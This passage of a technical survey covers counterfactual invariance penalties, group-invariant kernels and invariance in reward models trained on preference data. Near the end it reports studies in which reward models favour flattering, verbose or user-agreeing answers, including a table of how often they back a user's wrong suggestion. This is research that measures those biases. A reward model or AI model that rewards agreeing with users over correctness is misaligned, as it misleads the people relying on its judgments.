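Counterfactual invariance also gives some protection against distribution shift. Suppose the causal relations and the overall frequency of each label stay the same, and only the non-causal link between Z and Y changes. Under conditions much like those in the table, the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of all such models on the new data. If there is a hidden common cause, its effect on the label must also add to the input's effect. A model that is not counterfactually invariant may still do better. For example, if a feature equals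 1 only when Y and Z are both 1, a 1 guarantees that the label is 1 in every environment, but a counterfactually invariant model cannot use that feature.

### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

The independence conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because they apply to distributions rather than to each example. Suppose that changing the genre from horror to comedy turns the output from negative to positive for half of the reviews and from positive to negative for the other half. The output is positive half the time in both genres, so the marginal MMD is zero even though every output depends on genre. A small average also hid opposite effects in the ActorCorr experiment of Grunenwald and colleagues.

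Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that this problem is general: no set of independence conditions bounds how often a model's output would change if Z changed. They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if none of its inputs depends causally on Z. If every input does, only constant functions are counterfactually invariant. The second result concerns only exact invariance, so a useful model could still be approximately invariant. The first result is more serious for the penalties because, without a bound, a low MMD alone is no evidence of even approximate invariance.

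Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, make the same criticism of Veitch and colleagues and look for a sufficient condition. They weaken the goal, requiring only that the distribution of outputs, given what has been observed, stay the same when Z changes. They prove that this holds if the output is independent of the attribute and certain other chosen variables, given a set S of adjustment variables. The proof assumes that the causal graph is known and that the observed inputs determine the hidden noise behind them. They acknowledge that the assumption about noise is strong and untestable, but argue that any guarantee from observational data needs a comparable assumption. The independence condition is also demanding, because if the attribute and the other chosen variables include all of the model's inputs, the output can depend only on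 S.

### Stress tests

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the penalties reduce sensitivity in practice. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each penalty at various strengths, using a Gaussian kernel. In an artificial test, the model predicted the ratings of Amazon clothing reviews. They added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and made the suffix agree with the label in only 30% of the training examples. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. Ratings influence the text, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. It reduced the share of changed labels to 1.4%, while the best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties could also make the model insensitive to the suffix, but they greatly reduced its accuracy.

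Two further tests used real sentiment as the attribute, with the star rating as a proxy for it. In one, the model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful, which calls for the marginal penalty. In the other, it predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which influences the text and so calls for the conditional penalty. Both tests measured how much the models' predictions changed when positive adjectives were replaced with negative ones and vice versa. In both, models with a lower value of the appropriate MMD were less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty. One possible reason, suggested by the film example above, is that a model can use the attribute to equalise its outputs.

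The appropriate penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance once the link had reversed strongly enough. In natural language inference, with negation words as the shortcut, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst subpopulation and lowered average accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input.

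Swapping adjectives captures only a small part of how a review would change if its sentiment changed, so these tests can't establish full counterfactual invariance. The theory also assumes that no other common cause links Z to the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. If one does, the penalty will discard useful information.

### Applying the appropriate condition

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence condition is right for all the common kinds of shift. In their tests on Colored MNIST, matching the distribution of features across environments did no better than ERM. Marginal matching had an OOD accuracy of 29.7% and conditional matching 29.4%, compared with 30.9% for ERM and 50.0% for IRM. Their method, which derives the condition from the causal graph and applies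 it to the colour itself, reached 70.4%. The other methods compared only environments, so recording the attribute evidently mattered as much as the form of the penalty.

The conditional penalty is estimated from small training batches that must be split by label as well as by attribute, so each comparison may use only a handful of examples. Makar and colleagues avoid splitting by label by weighting each example by P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where y is its label and v is its attribute. The weights make label and attribute independent in the training data, so the marginal condition becomes correct even when the label affects the input.

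The method was tested on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of the women and half of the men had it. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

| Training | Shifted data | Data like the training data |
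|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal MMD without weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional MMD | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Marginal MMD with weights | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The conditional penalty is theoretically correct here too, and Makar and colleagues attribute its weaker result to noisy estimates.

Continuous labels make the problem worse, because each exact label usually occurs only once. A common remedy is to use regression to subtract whatever the label predicts and then measure the dependence that remains. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, reduce this to a single regression. Their penalty, CIRCE, is the squared size of the covariance between the model's features φ(X) and the residual

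ψ(Z, Y) − E[ψ(Z, Y) | Y],

where ψ lists kernel features of the attribute and label. The residual doesn't involve the model, so trainers can fit the regression once, on separate data, before training starts. The criterion that Quinzan and colleagues use, HSCIC, which *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020) introduced, needs three regressions, two of them repeated on every batch. In a synthetic test with 20-dimensional labels, HSCIC failed completely while CIRCE still worked. When the task was to estimate the camera angle in photographs of faces, with the direction of the light as the shortcut, CIRCE's advantage was small.

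Errors in the regression can also look like dependence. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third and are otherwise unrelated. They are independent given the exact value of the third variable, but no realistic regression would discover this, so they appear strongly dependent. In training, such a false positive would penalise a model that is already conditionally independent of the attribute. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) describes how to reduce false positives by splitting the data, using auxiliary data and fitting simpler functions. He, Pogodin and colleagues consider CIRCE useful as a penalty but a poor statistical test, so a low CIRCE value is weak evidence that the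 dependence has gone.

Behnam and Wang try to choose the condition from the data. They use HSIC to measure how far the features violate each of three conditions: independence from the environment, independence from the environment given the label, and the invariance that IRM seeks. Training then mainly penalises violations of the least-violated condition, on the theory that only the correct one is compatible with accurate prediction. On Colored MNIST, the method selected independence given the label in 92% of runs and reached an OOD accuracy of 45.2%, below chance but well above ERM's 27.2%. CIRCE enforced the same condition and scored 10.3%, so the choice of condition can't fully explain the gain. Behnam and Wang also used test accuracy to set the penalty weight. With a frozen image network, their method beat the others by two to four points on three DomainBed datasets. In a single test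 where they fine-tuned the whole network and held out photographs, it scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%.

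## How is a group-invariant kernel built?

Penalties on dependence require training examples labelled with the shortcut, and even a penalty of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the shortcut. A group-invariant kernel guarantees invariance for every input, but someone has to list the changes that should not matter, and those changes have to form a transformation group.

### Groups, orbits and the Haar measure

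A *transformation group* G is a set of operations that includes the operation that changes nothing, the reverse of each operation, and the combination of any two. The 120 ways of reordering five items form such a group. Rotations by at most 20 degrees do not, because two in a row can add up to more than 20 degrees.

The *orbit* of an input x is the set of all inputs that the group can turn x into. Because every operation can be undone, two orbits are either identical or share no members. An invariant function takes the same value on every input in an orbit.

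The *Haar measure* is the uniform distribution over the group. In a finite group, it gives each of the |G| operations a probability of 1/|G|, and for rotations, it makes every angle equally likely. If g is uniformly random and h is any fixed operation in the group, then h followed by g is also a uniformly random operation. Only *compact* groups have a uniform probability distribution. The group of all shifts along an infinite line, for example, does not have one.

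### The Haar-integration kernel

The construction comes from Haasdonk, Vossen and Burkhardt (2005), in *Invariance in Kernel Methods by Haar-Integration Kernels*. They start with an ordinary kernel k₀ and average it over all transformed versions of both inputs:

K(x, z) = average of k₀(gx, g′z) over independent, uniformly random g and g′ in G.

For an infinite group the average is an integral, hence the name.

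K is invariant because replacing x with hx, for any h in the group, only reorders the terms in the average. The terms become k₀(ghx, g′z). As g runs through the group, gh equals each operation a exactly once, because gh = a has the single solution g = ah⁻¹. Therefore K(hx, z) = K(x, z), and the same argument applies to z.

K is also a genuine kernel, unlike several earlier similarity scores with built-in invariance. If φ lists the features of k₀, then K(x, z) is the inner product of φ̄(x) and φ̄(z), where φ̄(x) is the average of φ(gx) over the group. This average is the mean vector of the orbit of x, the same kind of vector that MMD compares.

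Standard kernel methods, such as support vector machines and ridge regression, produce predictors of the form

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and training sets the weights α. Each term stays the same when hx replaces x, so f(hx) = f(x). This is true whatever the weights are, and therefore whatever shortcuts the training data contain. It also protects against one kind of distribution shift. If the test inputs differ from familiar ones only by operations in the group, and the labels stay the same, the accuracy of f does not change at all.

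### An example with two operations

The smallest useful group contains two operations: keep the input x, or flip its sign to −x. Take the kernel k₀(x, z) = (1 + x·z)², where x·z is the inner product. Flipping either input changes x·z to −x·z, and flipping both changes nothing. Half of the four combinations therefore give (1 + x·z)² and half give (1 − x·z)², so

K(x, z) = ½(1 + x·z)² + ½(1 − x·z)² = 1 + (x·z)².

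For x·z = 0.6, the two squares are 2.56 and 0.16, and the kernel's value falls from 2.56 to their average, 1.36.

Averaging over the group removes the term 2x·z, which came from the linear features, the coordinates of x. These change sign when x does, so they average to zero. Products of two coordinates keep their sign, so the kernel can still learn the exclusive-or of two ±1 coordinates. It can't learn the sign of x₁ from any amount of data, because x and −x have opposite labels and every predictor built from the kernel gives them the same output.

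Averaging can also remove too much when k₀ is too simple. With k₀(x, z) = x·z, the average over the two operations is 0 for all inputs, so the resulting model is useless. Haasdonk and colleagues found that polynomial kernels of low degree work for some complete groups but cannot express invariance to a limited range of rotations. The Gaussian kernel worked in every case they tried.

### The cost of exact averaging

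Each value of K requires |G|² evaluations of k₀. If G consists of the 120 orderings of five items, that is 14,400 evaluations. A training set of 1,000 examples has about 500,000 pairs, so computing the kernel matrix takes about 7 billion evaluations of k₀.

The calculation is simpler when k₀ depends only on distances or inner products and the operations preserve these, as rotations and reorderings do. Transforming both inputs is then equivalent to transforming one of them by g⁻¹g′, so a single average over the group is enough. In the example, this reduces the count to about 60 million. But 20 items have 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so even a single average is infeasible. Even without this averaging, the training time of kernel methods usually grows with the cube of the number of examples.

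### Random features from transformed templates

Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio (2015), in *Learning with Group Invariant Features*, replace the exact kernel with a finite list of features whose inner product approximates an invariant kernel. A linear model on these features then does the work of the kernel method. They compute the features as follows:

1. Draw m random vectors, called *templates*, with as many coordinates as the input and a length close to 1.
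2. Apply r randomly chosen group operations to each template and store the results.
3. For an input x, compute its inner products with the r stored versions of each template.
4. For each template, record what share of these r numbers lies below each of 2n + 1 evenly spaced thresholds.

The fourth step gives a binned version of the cumulative distribution of the inner products, which doesn't depend on their order. This makes the features invariant. If the operations preserve inner products, then gx·t = x·g⁻¹t, so transforming x only reorders the complete list of inner products between x and the transformed templates. With the sign-flip group and a template for which x·t = 0.6, the list is 0.6 and −0.6 for x, and −0.6 and 0.6 for −x. At thresholds −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, both lists give the features 0, ½, ½, ½ and 1.

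The method takes less computation because it transforms only the templates, and only once. However, if the r operations are only a sample of the group, transforming x changes the list slightly, so the invariance is approximate.

As the numbers of templates, samples and thresholds grow, the inner product of two feature lists approaches a kernel that is close to

s − (average of ‖gx − g′z‖ over g and g′) / √(2πd),

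where d is the number of input coordinates and s is a constant slightly above 1. Two inputs are therefore similar if their orbits are close on average. Mroueh and colleagues call this average a distance between orbits, but it isn't zero between an orbit and itself. For a unit vector x and the sign-flip group, it is 1 between the orbit of x and itself, 1.34 to the orbit of a unit vector z with x·z = 0.6, and 1.41 if x·z = 0 (leaving out the factor 1/√(2πd)).

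For N inputs, the approximation error is at most ε for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, if

n ≥ 3/ε,  m ≥ (9C₁/ε²)·log(N/δ)  and  r ≥ (9C₂/ε²)·log(Nm/δ),

where C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. None of these numbers depends on the size of the group, so the method can handle very large or infinite groups. Halving ε takes about four times as many templates and group samples. The bound is less reassuring for large inputs. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the whole distance term varies by less than 0.03, so ε would have to be far smaller than that to distinguish orbits. The bound is probably loose, since the features worked well on such images.

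Mroueh and colleagues tested the features on three kinds of data. The first was an artificial set of all 32,768 five-character sequences from an eight-letter alphabet, labelled by whether they contained two particular characters in any position. With 25 templates, the features led to higher accuracy than either the raw sequences or counts of each character, which are also invariant to reordering. The exact Haar-integration kernel was the most accurate, but with more templates the features nearly matched it. Sampling fewer of the 120 orderings reduced accuracy only slightly.

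A linear classifier trained on 1,000 MNIST examples per digit reached 98.97% accuracy using templates shifted by up to 3 pixels and rotated by up to 20 degrees.

The third test is the closest to a shortcut problem, because the training and test speakers differed. The task was to recognise spoken digits in recordings of 326 men, women and children, using templates shifted in pitch by up to four semitones and played at half to double speed. A classifier trained on women remained accurate on children, but one trained on men did much worse, possibly because men's voices differ more from children's in pitch. That would fit the theory, whose guarantees don't cover changes outside the range of the transformations.

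### Local invariance

Full invariance is often too strong. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a kernel invariant under all rotations can't distinguish them. Haasdonk and colleagues therefore also average over a limited range of operations. A wider range gives more invariance, and a range containing only the identity operation gives back k₀.

Haasdonk and colleagues tested this on 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel had an error rate of 4.5%. Averaging over small rotations lowered it to 3.9%, and averaging over shifts of up to two pixels lowered it to 3.2%. They selected the settings on the test images, so all their error rates are somewhat optimistic. People misclassify about 2.5% of the same test set.

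An established alternative also had an error of 3.2%. It trains a support vector machine, adds shifted copies of the examples that determine its decision boundary, and trains again. In a comparison with fixed settings, the two methods had almost the same error, but the averaged kernel took 334 seconds to train instead of 2,902, and its final model stored about 410 examples instead of 4,240. Unoptimised code for the alternative may explain part of the difference in time.

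A fixed range treats a rotation of 19 degrees as fully acceptable and one of 21 degrees as irrelevant. Raj, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Local Group Invariant Representations via Orbit Embeddings*, use a smooth distribution q over the group instead, which can make large transformations gradually less likely:

K_q(x, z) = average of k₀(gx, g′z) over independent g and g′ drawn from q.

In the sign-flip example, suppose q flips the sign with probability p. The average of the linear features then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p instead of vanishing, and the kernel becomes

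K_q(x, z) = 1 + 2(1 − 2p)²·x·z + (x·z)².

For x·z = 0.6 this is 2.56 at p = 0, 2.13 at p = 0.1 and 1.36 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 the predictor can still use the linear features, but it needs larger weights, which regularisation discourages. Local invariance therefore favours invariant predictors but doesn't guarantee them. But it also works for groups that are not compact, such as shifts and changes of scale, because q doesn't have to be uniform.

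Raj and colleagues also argue that the kernel behind Mroueh and colleagues' features, which is based on average distance, may be too simple for complicated decision boundaries. They start from a Gaussian kernel and approximate K_q with averaged waves e^(−iω·gx), where the random vectors ω act as templates. The number of templates and group samples that their bound requires again grows with 1/ε² and in proportion to d.

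They compared the methods on three datasets. One contains 7,165 molecules, each described by a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to atoms. The task is to predict the energy needed to break the molecule into atoms. Renumbering the atoms reorders the matrix without changing the energy. Rotated MNIST contains digits turned by random angles, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

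| Features | Molecules, error (kcal/mol) | Rotated MNIST, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features without invariance | 14.01 | 87.75 | 61.02 |
| Mroueh and colleagues | 12.25 | 93.81 | – |
| Raj and colleagues | 10.82 | 96.83 | 64.19 |
| Raj and colleagues, with a second layer of random features | 10.05 | 97.18 | 67.32 |

For the molecules, 70 random reorderings out of 23! possible ones were enough for a clear gain. Sorting each matrix into a standard order, which also removes the effect of the numbering, gave an error of 12.89.

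The best distribution q depended on the dataset. On Rotated MNIST it was nearly uniform, with the most likely rotation only about 1.5 times as likely as the least likely. On CIFAR-10 most rotations were within about 20 degrees, and wider distributions reduced accuracy. On Rotated MNIST the method was more accurate than an ordinary convolutional network (94.97%) and came close to one with rotations built in (97.72%). On CIFAR-10 it was far less accurate than convolutional networks, because it treats an image as one long vector and ignores which pixels are neighbours.

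### How much data does invariance save?

An invariant kernel can learn from fewer examples because each example stands for its whole orbit. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, prove that for groups that reorder the d input coordinates, the saving approaches a factor of |G|, but only as the dataset becomes very large.

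If a linear function of d coordinates is invariant under all d! reorderings, it must be a multiple of the sum of the coordinates. Invariance therefore reduces the number of free weights from d to 1, a factor of d rather than d!. The d cyclic shifts alone give the same reduction. The larger group has an advantage only for more complicated functions, which take more data to fit.

In an experiment with 12 coordinates, Bietti and colleagues compared shifts within two blocks of six (36 operations) and shifts within six blocks of two (64 operations). The gain appeared at a smaller sample size for the two blocks of six, as the theory predicts. They also extended the analysis to sets of reorderings that are not groups, such as small local deformations, where the saving can still grow exponentially with d.

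A hard problem stays hard even with this reduction in the number of examples needed. If a function of 20 coordinates is known only to have no sudden jumps, halving the error takes about 1,400 times as many examples. Cyclic shifts can provide the equivalent of at most 20 times as many, which lowers the error by only about 25%.

*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies inputs with a large number of coordinates, d, when the number of examples grows as a power of d. Invariance then reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of d^α, where α depends on the group. For cyclic shifts, α is 1, so the factor equals the size of the group. For signals made up of d waves, the group of all shifts is infinite, but the factor is still d. For square images that shift only horizontally, it is √d.

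Mei and colleagues also compare two simpler ways to use a known group. Adding every transformed copy of every example to the training set, then applying ridge regression with k₀, gives exactly the same predictor as the invariant kernel but takes more computation. Training without invariance and averaging the predictions over the group afterwards makes the predictor invariant but hardly more accurate. When an ordinary kernel has too little data to learn the more complicated parts of a function, it predicts roughly zero for them, and averaging leaves those predictions near zero.

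Continuous groups can save more. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, show that the best achievable error is proportional to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the variance of the label noise, s the smoothness of the target function, and V and d the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. A finite group divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. A continuous group can also lower d. For example, rotations in three dimensions form a three-dimensional group and can reduce d from 10 to 7. If s = 7, reducing the error tenfold then takes 32 times as many examples instead of 52. *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (2026) derives a similar reduction in dimension for methods that find low-dimensional structure in unlabelled data, and *Reinforcement Learning Using known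 Invariances* (2025) gives guarantees for reinforcement learning with invariant kernels.

These results leave open whether the gains are computationally feasible, since the method that attains the rate of Tahmasebi and Jegelka averages over the whole group. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, replace averaging with constraints. If the predictor is a weighted sum of r features, invariance under one operation is a set of linear equations in the weights. Their algorithm draws random operations and keeps those that rule out some remaining combination of weights. With high probability, it needs to keep at most r operations to enforce invariance under the entire group, even an infinite one.

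The sign-flip group shows how this differs from averaging over random samples of the group. If six of ten random draws are flips, averaging multiplies the linear features by −0.2, so the result still depends on the sign. Requiring invariance under a single flip sets their weights to exactly zero. With a fixed, finite list of features, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves the full saving in data. For the broader class of functions that Tahmasebi and Jegelka study, it guarantees exact invariance, but its guaranteed error rate is only that of a method without invariance. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method can do better for that class.

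All of these theorems concern kernels or similar linear methods. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) measured the saving for small neural networks on a task with n-fold rotational symmetry, for seven values of n from 1 to 12. Theory predicts that doubling n halves the data an invariant network needs relative to an ordinary one. The estimated reduction was a factor of 2.4, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals included no saving, and a repetition with a finer range of training-set sizes was inconclusive. The theorems and this experiment also assume that test data resemble training data, so their results concern data efficiency rather than robustness to a spurious correlation that no longer holds.

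### What has to be true of the group

The guarantee requires that someone knows the group, that its operations are reversible, and that they leave the label unchanged.

If the operations change the label, more data cannot correct the resulting errors. Adly also trained networks that averaged over equally many rotations by the wrong angle. The study's clearest result was that these networks needed more data than networks with no constraint, and that their disadvantage grew with n.

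The step in the proof where gh runs through the whole group relies on the operations being reversible. If the only operations are "keep the image" and "remove its colour", nothing restores the colour. The averaged features of a colour photograph then combine the original and the grey version, while those of the grey version contain only the grey one, so a predictor can still distinguish them. Averaging over such operations still gives a valid kernel, and *Invariant Kernel Functions for Pattern Analysis and Machine Learning*, by Haasdonk and Burkhardt, includes them in its general framework, but exact invariance no longer follows. Rotations and reorderings are clearly reversible, but it is much less obvious that edits to text are.

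Soleymani and colleagues partly relax the requirement that the group be known. They assume the true group is an unknown subgroup of a known finite group and makes up at least a fixed fraction of it. Their algorithm draws random operations and keeps those that can be imposed as invariances without noticeably increasing the error on held-out data. The method works if the target function is typical of the functions with that symmetry.

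This procedure would be a poor way to find shortcuts. If the background helps to predict the label in the training data, imposing invariance to a change of background increases the held-out error, so the algorithm would reject the operation needed to remove the shortcut.

Even when the group is known, building in the invariance isn't always preferred. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) cites work on protein folding and molecular shapes in which researchers dropped built-in invariance and added transformed training examples instead.

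### Comparison with IRM

Unlike IRM, which needs several environments, a group-invariant kernel needs only one, but it also needs a list of transformations that should not change the prediction. In Colored MNIST, swapping red and green is reversible and does not affect which digit an image shows, so "keep" and "swap" form a group of two operations. In the two-bit version of the task, swapping flips the sign of the colour bit. Averaging the kernel (1 + x·z)² over the group therefore removes the colour and its product with the digit, but keeps the digit. The resulting predictor is as accurate as any invariant model can be. On the images, IRM needed two environments and fell somewhat short of that accuracy, but it did not require anyone to identify colour as the shortcut.

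The kernel would also work if colour matched the label equally often in every environment, a case in which IRM would fail. But the kernel does not protect against shortcuts missing from the list, such as pen-stroke thickness. IRM could discard those if their link to the label differed between environments.

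## What changes when the data are preferences?

IRM and the kernel methods were developed for single labelled examples, such as a photograph marked "cow". Preference data consist of pairs, which changes both what can act as a shortcut and what an invariance penalty measures.

### A classifier of differences

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), the reward margin is w·(φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the Bradley-Terry loss is then the logistic regression loss on the difference between the two responses' features. The regression has no constant term because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the margin.

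A feature of the prompt alone cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared, so the topic of a question can't be a shortcut the way a grassy background can. A shortcut has to be something that differs between the responses, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. The prompt can still affect how much such a difference counts. For example, a reward model can learn to favour long answers to history questions and short answers to arithmetic questions.

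One problem with IRM is that a feature revealing only the environment can pass its test and still predict the label. Preference data remove this problem because the order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary, so knowing only the environment doesn't help predict which one is better. But a reward model that recognises the environment from the prompt can still use a different shortcut in each environment.

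### The IRMv1 penalty for pairs

With a reward margin of m and IRMv1's dummy number w, the loss is −log σ(wm), and its derivative at w = 1 is −m·σ(−m). The penalty for an environment is therefore

(average of m·σ(−m) over its pairs)².

Pairs that the reward model orders correctly contribute positive terms, and the others contribute negative terms. A margin of 2 contributes 0.24 and a margin of −2 contributes −1.76, so about 7.4 correct pairs balance one wrong pair. At that ratio the model is right 88% of the time, which is the probability that a margin of 2 implies. In this example the penalty measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) similarly treats calibration in every environment as an instance of the invariance that IRM seeks.

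### Annotators with different error rates

This causes a difficulty when some annotators make more mistakes than others. The argument is a derivation from the formula above, not a published finding. Take pairs with the same clear-cut difference, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a simple question, and a reward model that always scores the better answer higher by m. If annotators flip a fraction ε of the labels, the average inside the penalty is

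m·(1 − ε − σ(m)).

This is zero if m = 0 or m = ln((1 − ε)/ε). If annotators flip 10% of the labels in one environment, the best margin there is ln 9, about 2.2. If they flip 25% in another, the best margin is ln 3, about 1.1. Only m = 0 gives zero in both environments, so a reward model that scores only correctness fails the test.

With equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM gives a margin of 1.55. As λ increases, IRMv1 first lowers this to about 1.4. When λ passes about 18, the best margin drops abruptly to about 0.1, then shrinks towards 0. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly but gives them almost equal rewards. By contrast, IRMv1 would not penalise a shortcut that matched the labels in 60% of pairs in both environments.

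IRM tolerates label noise that averages zero, as in the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, but flipping labels moves the average label towards one half. V-REx has the same difficulty as IRMv1 because it equalises the losses, and the two losses here differ by 0.15m.

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) report an analogous result for classification in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*. They added different amounts of noise to the inputs in two environments and found that IRMv1 and V-REx at full strength always predict 0. Their alternative equalises the average product of output and label across environments, which independent input noise leaves unchanged. This method would not help with flipped labels, because the average product is then 0.8m in one environment and 0.5m in the other.

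Giving each environment its own scale would account for the different error rates, but it would also remove IRMv1's penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that halving every reward difference lowers 90% label accuracy to 75%, matching the two error rates above. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a scale to represent how committed an annotator is. However, IRMv1 tests only the scale of the output, so if each environment had its own best scale, the penalty would be zero for every reward model, including one that scores responses by length.

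The penalty alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. A shortcut that is right in 90% of pairs in one environment and 75% in the other gives the same numbers as a correct reward with annotators who are more careless in the second environment. Comparing several features could help, because a change of scale shrinks all their weights by the same factor, whereas a weaker shortcut changes its own weight relative to the others.

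### What could serve as an environment?

Preference datasets often record the annotator, the subject of the prompt, the language and the models that wrote the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 language models. The prompts cover general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people judged the responses, and each comparison received three to five judgments.

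With only about 20 to 30 judgments per person, there are probably too few to treat each annotator as an environment. Annotators may also disagree because they want different things, not because some are careless. In that case, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the underlying mix of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise choices are not enough.

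Grouping the data by subject or language gives larger environments, but these also differ in other ways. One company supplied the annotators for general questions, science and code, and another supplied those for the other languages. The first company's annotators usually called one answer "better", while the second company's verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The code prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, which somewhat favours the first explanation. Either way, the best margin probably differs between these environments for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

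Grouping preference pairs by source model gives useful environments if both responses in a pair come from the same model, because that model's general style then largely cancels out. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the two responses always come from different models, so a particular model's style can be a shortcut.

Kernel penalties need labels for the shortcut instead, and Ye and colleagues note that these are often hard to get for preference data. A program can label length by counting words, but someone has to read both the prompt and the answer to judge whether the answer flatters the user. Researchers often use another language model for this, which may have its own biases.

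### When length is part of quality

A longer answer may be better because it contains more information, whereas grass is never part of a cow. The value of length also depends on the request. If length improves explanations of code but harms answers to simple factual questions, the link between length and preference changes between environments for a good reason, but IRM would still treat it as unstable.

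Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compare models' preferences with people's instead of expecting models to ignore such features. They rewrote answers to be longer, more like a list, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and collected human verdicts on 100 pairs for each change. The models they tested preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs. But people often preferred it too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. In the reward models' training data, people chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. A penalty that removed all dependence on structure would therefore remove part of a real preference. Human verdicts are still an imperfect standard, because people also chose the flattering answer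 about half the time.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid this problem by holding correctness fixed. They used school maths problems and compared an incorrect answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a verbose one (477 words). The length of the correct answer should not affect how often a reward model prefers it. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models did worse when it was verbose, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when they selected training data to prevent a preference for length.

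### What do tests with rewritten responses show?

Rewriting a response to change one attribute directly tests whether the reward is invariant to that attribute, but the rewrite may change more than intended. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a misspelled film review that began with a vowel and had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the change of first letter did not explain the 2-point rise.

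An attribute's effect on a reward model can be measured by rewriting a response to change the attribute, rewriting the result to change it back, and comparing the rewards of the two rewrites. Both rewrites may also change other features of the text. These side effects cancel if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their influence on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute. Measured this way, length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested.

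*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompts and responses of a standard test set in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or putting quotation marks around the text. All ten reward models tested became less accurate, in many cases falling below chance. Of the seven models that output a score, the one that was most accurate on the original test set was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

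One change exposed a shortcut in the test's maths problems, where every correct response gave the final answer in a box and every incorrect one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Some of the other changes, such as automatic paraphrases, may have altered the meaning slightly, so the losses they produced are probably harder to attribute to shortcuts.

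Fein and colleagues also tested how agreement with the user affects a reward model's scores. They kept only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agreed with a correct suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
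| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

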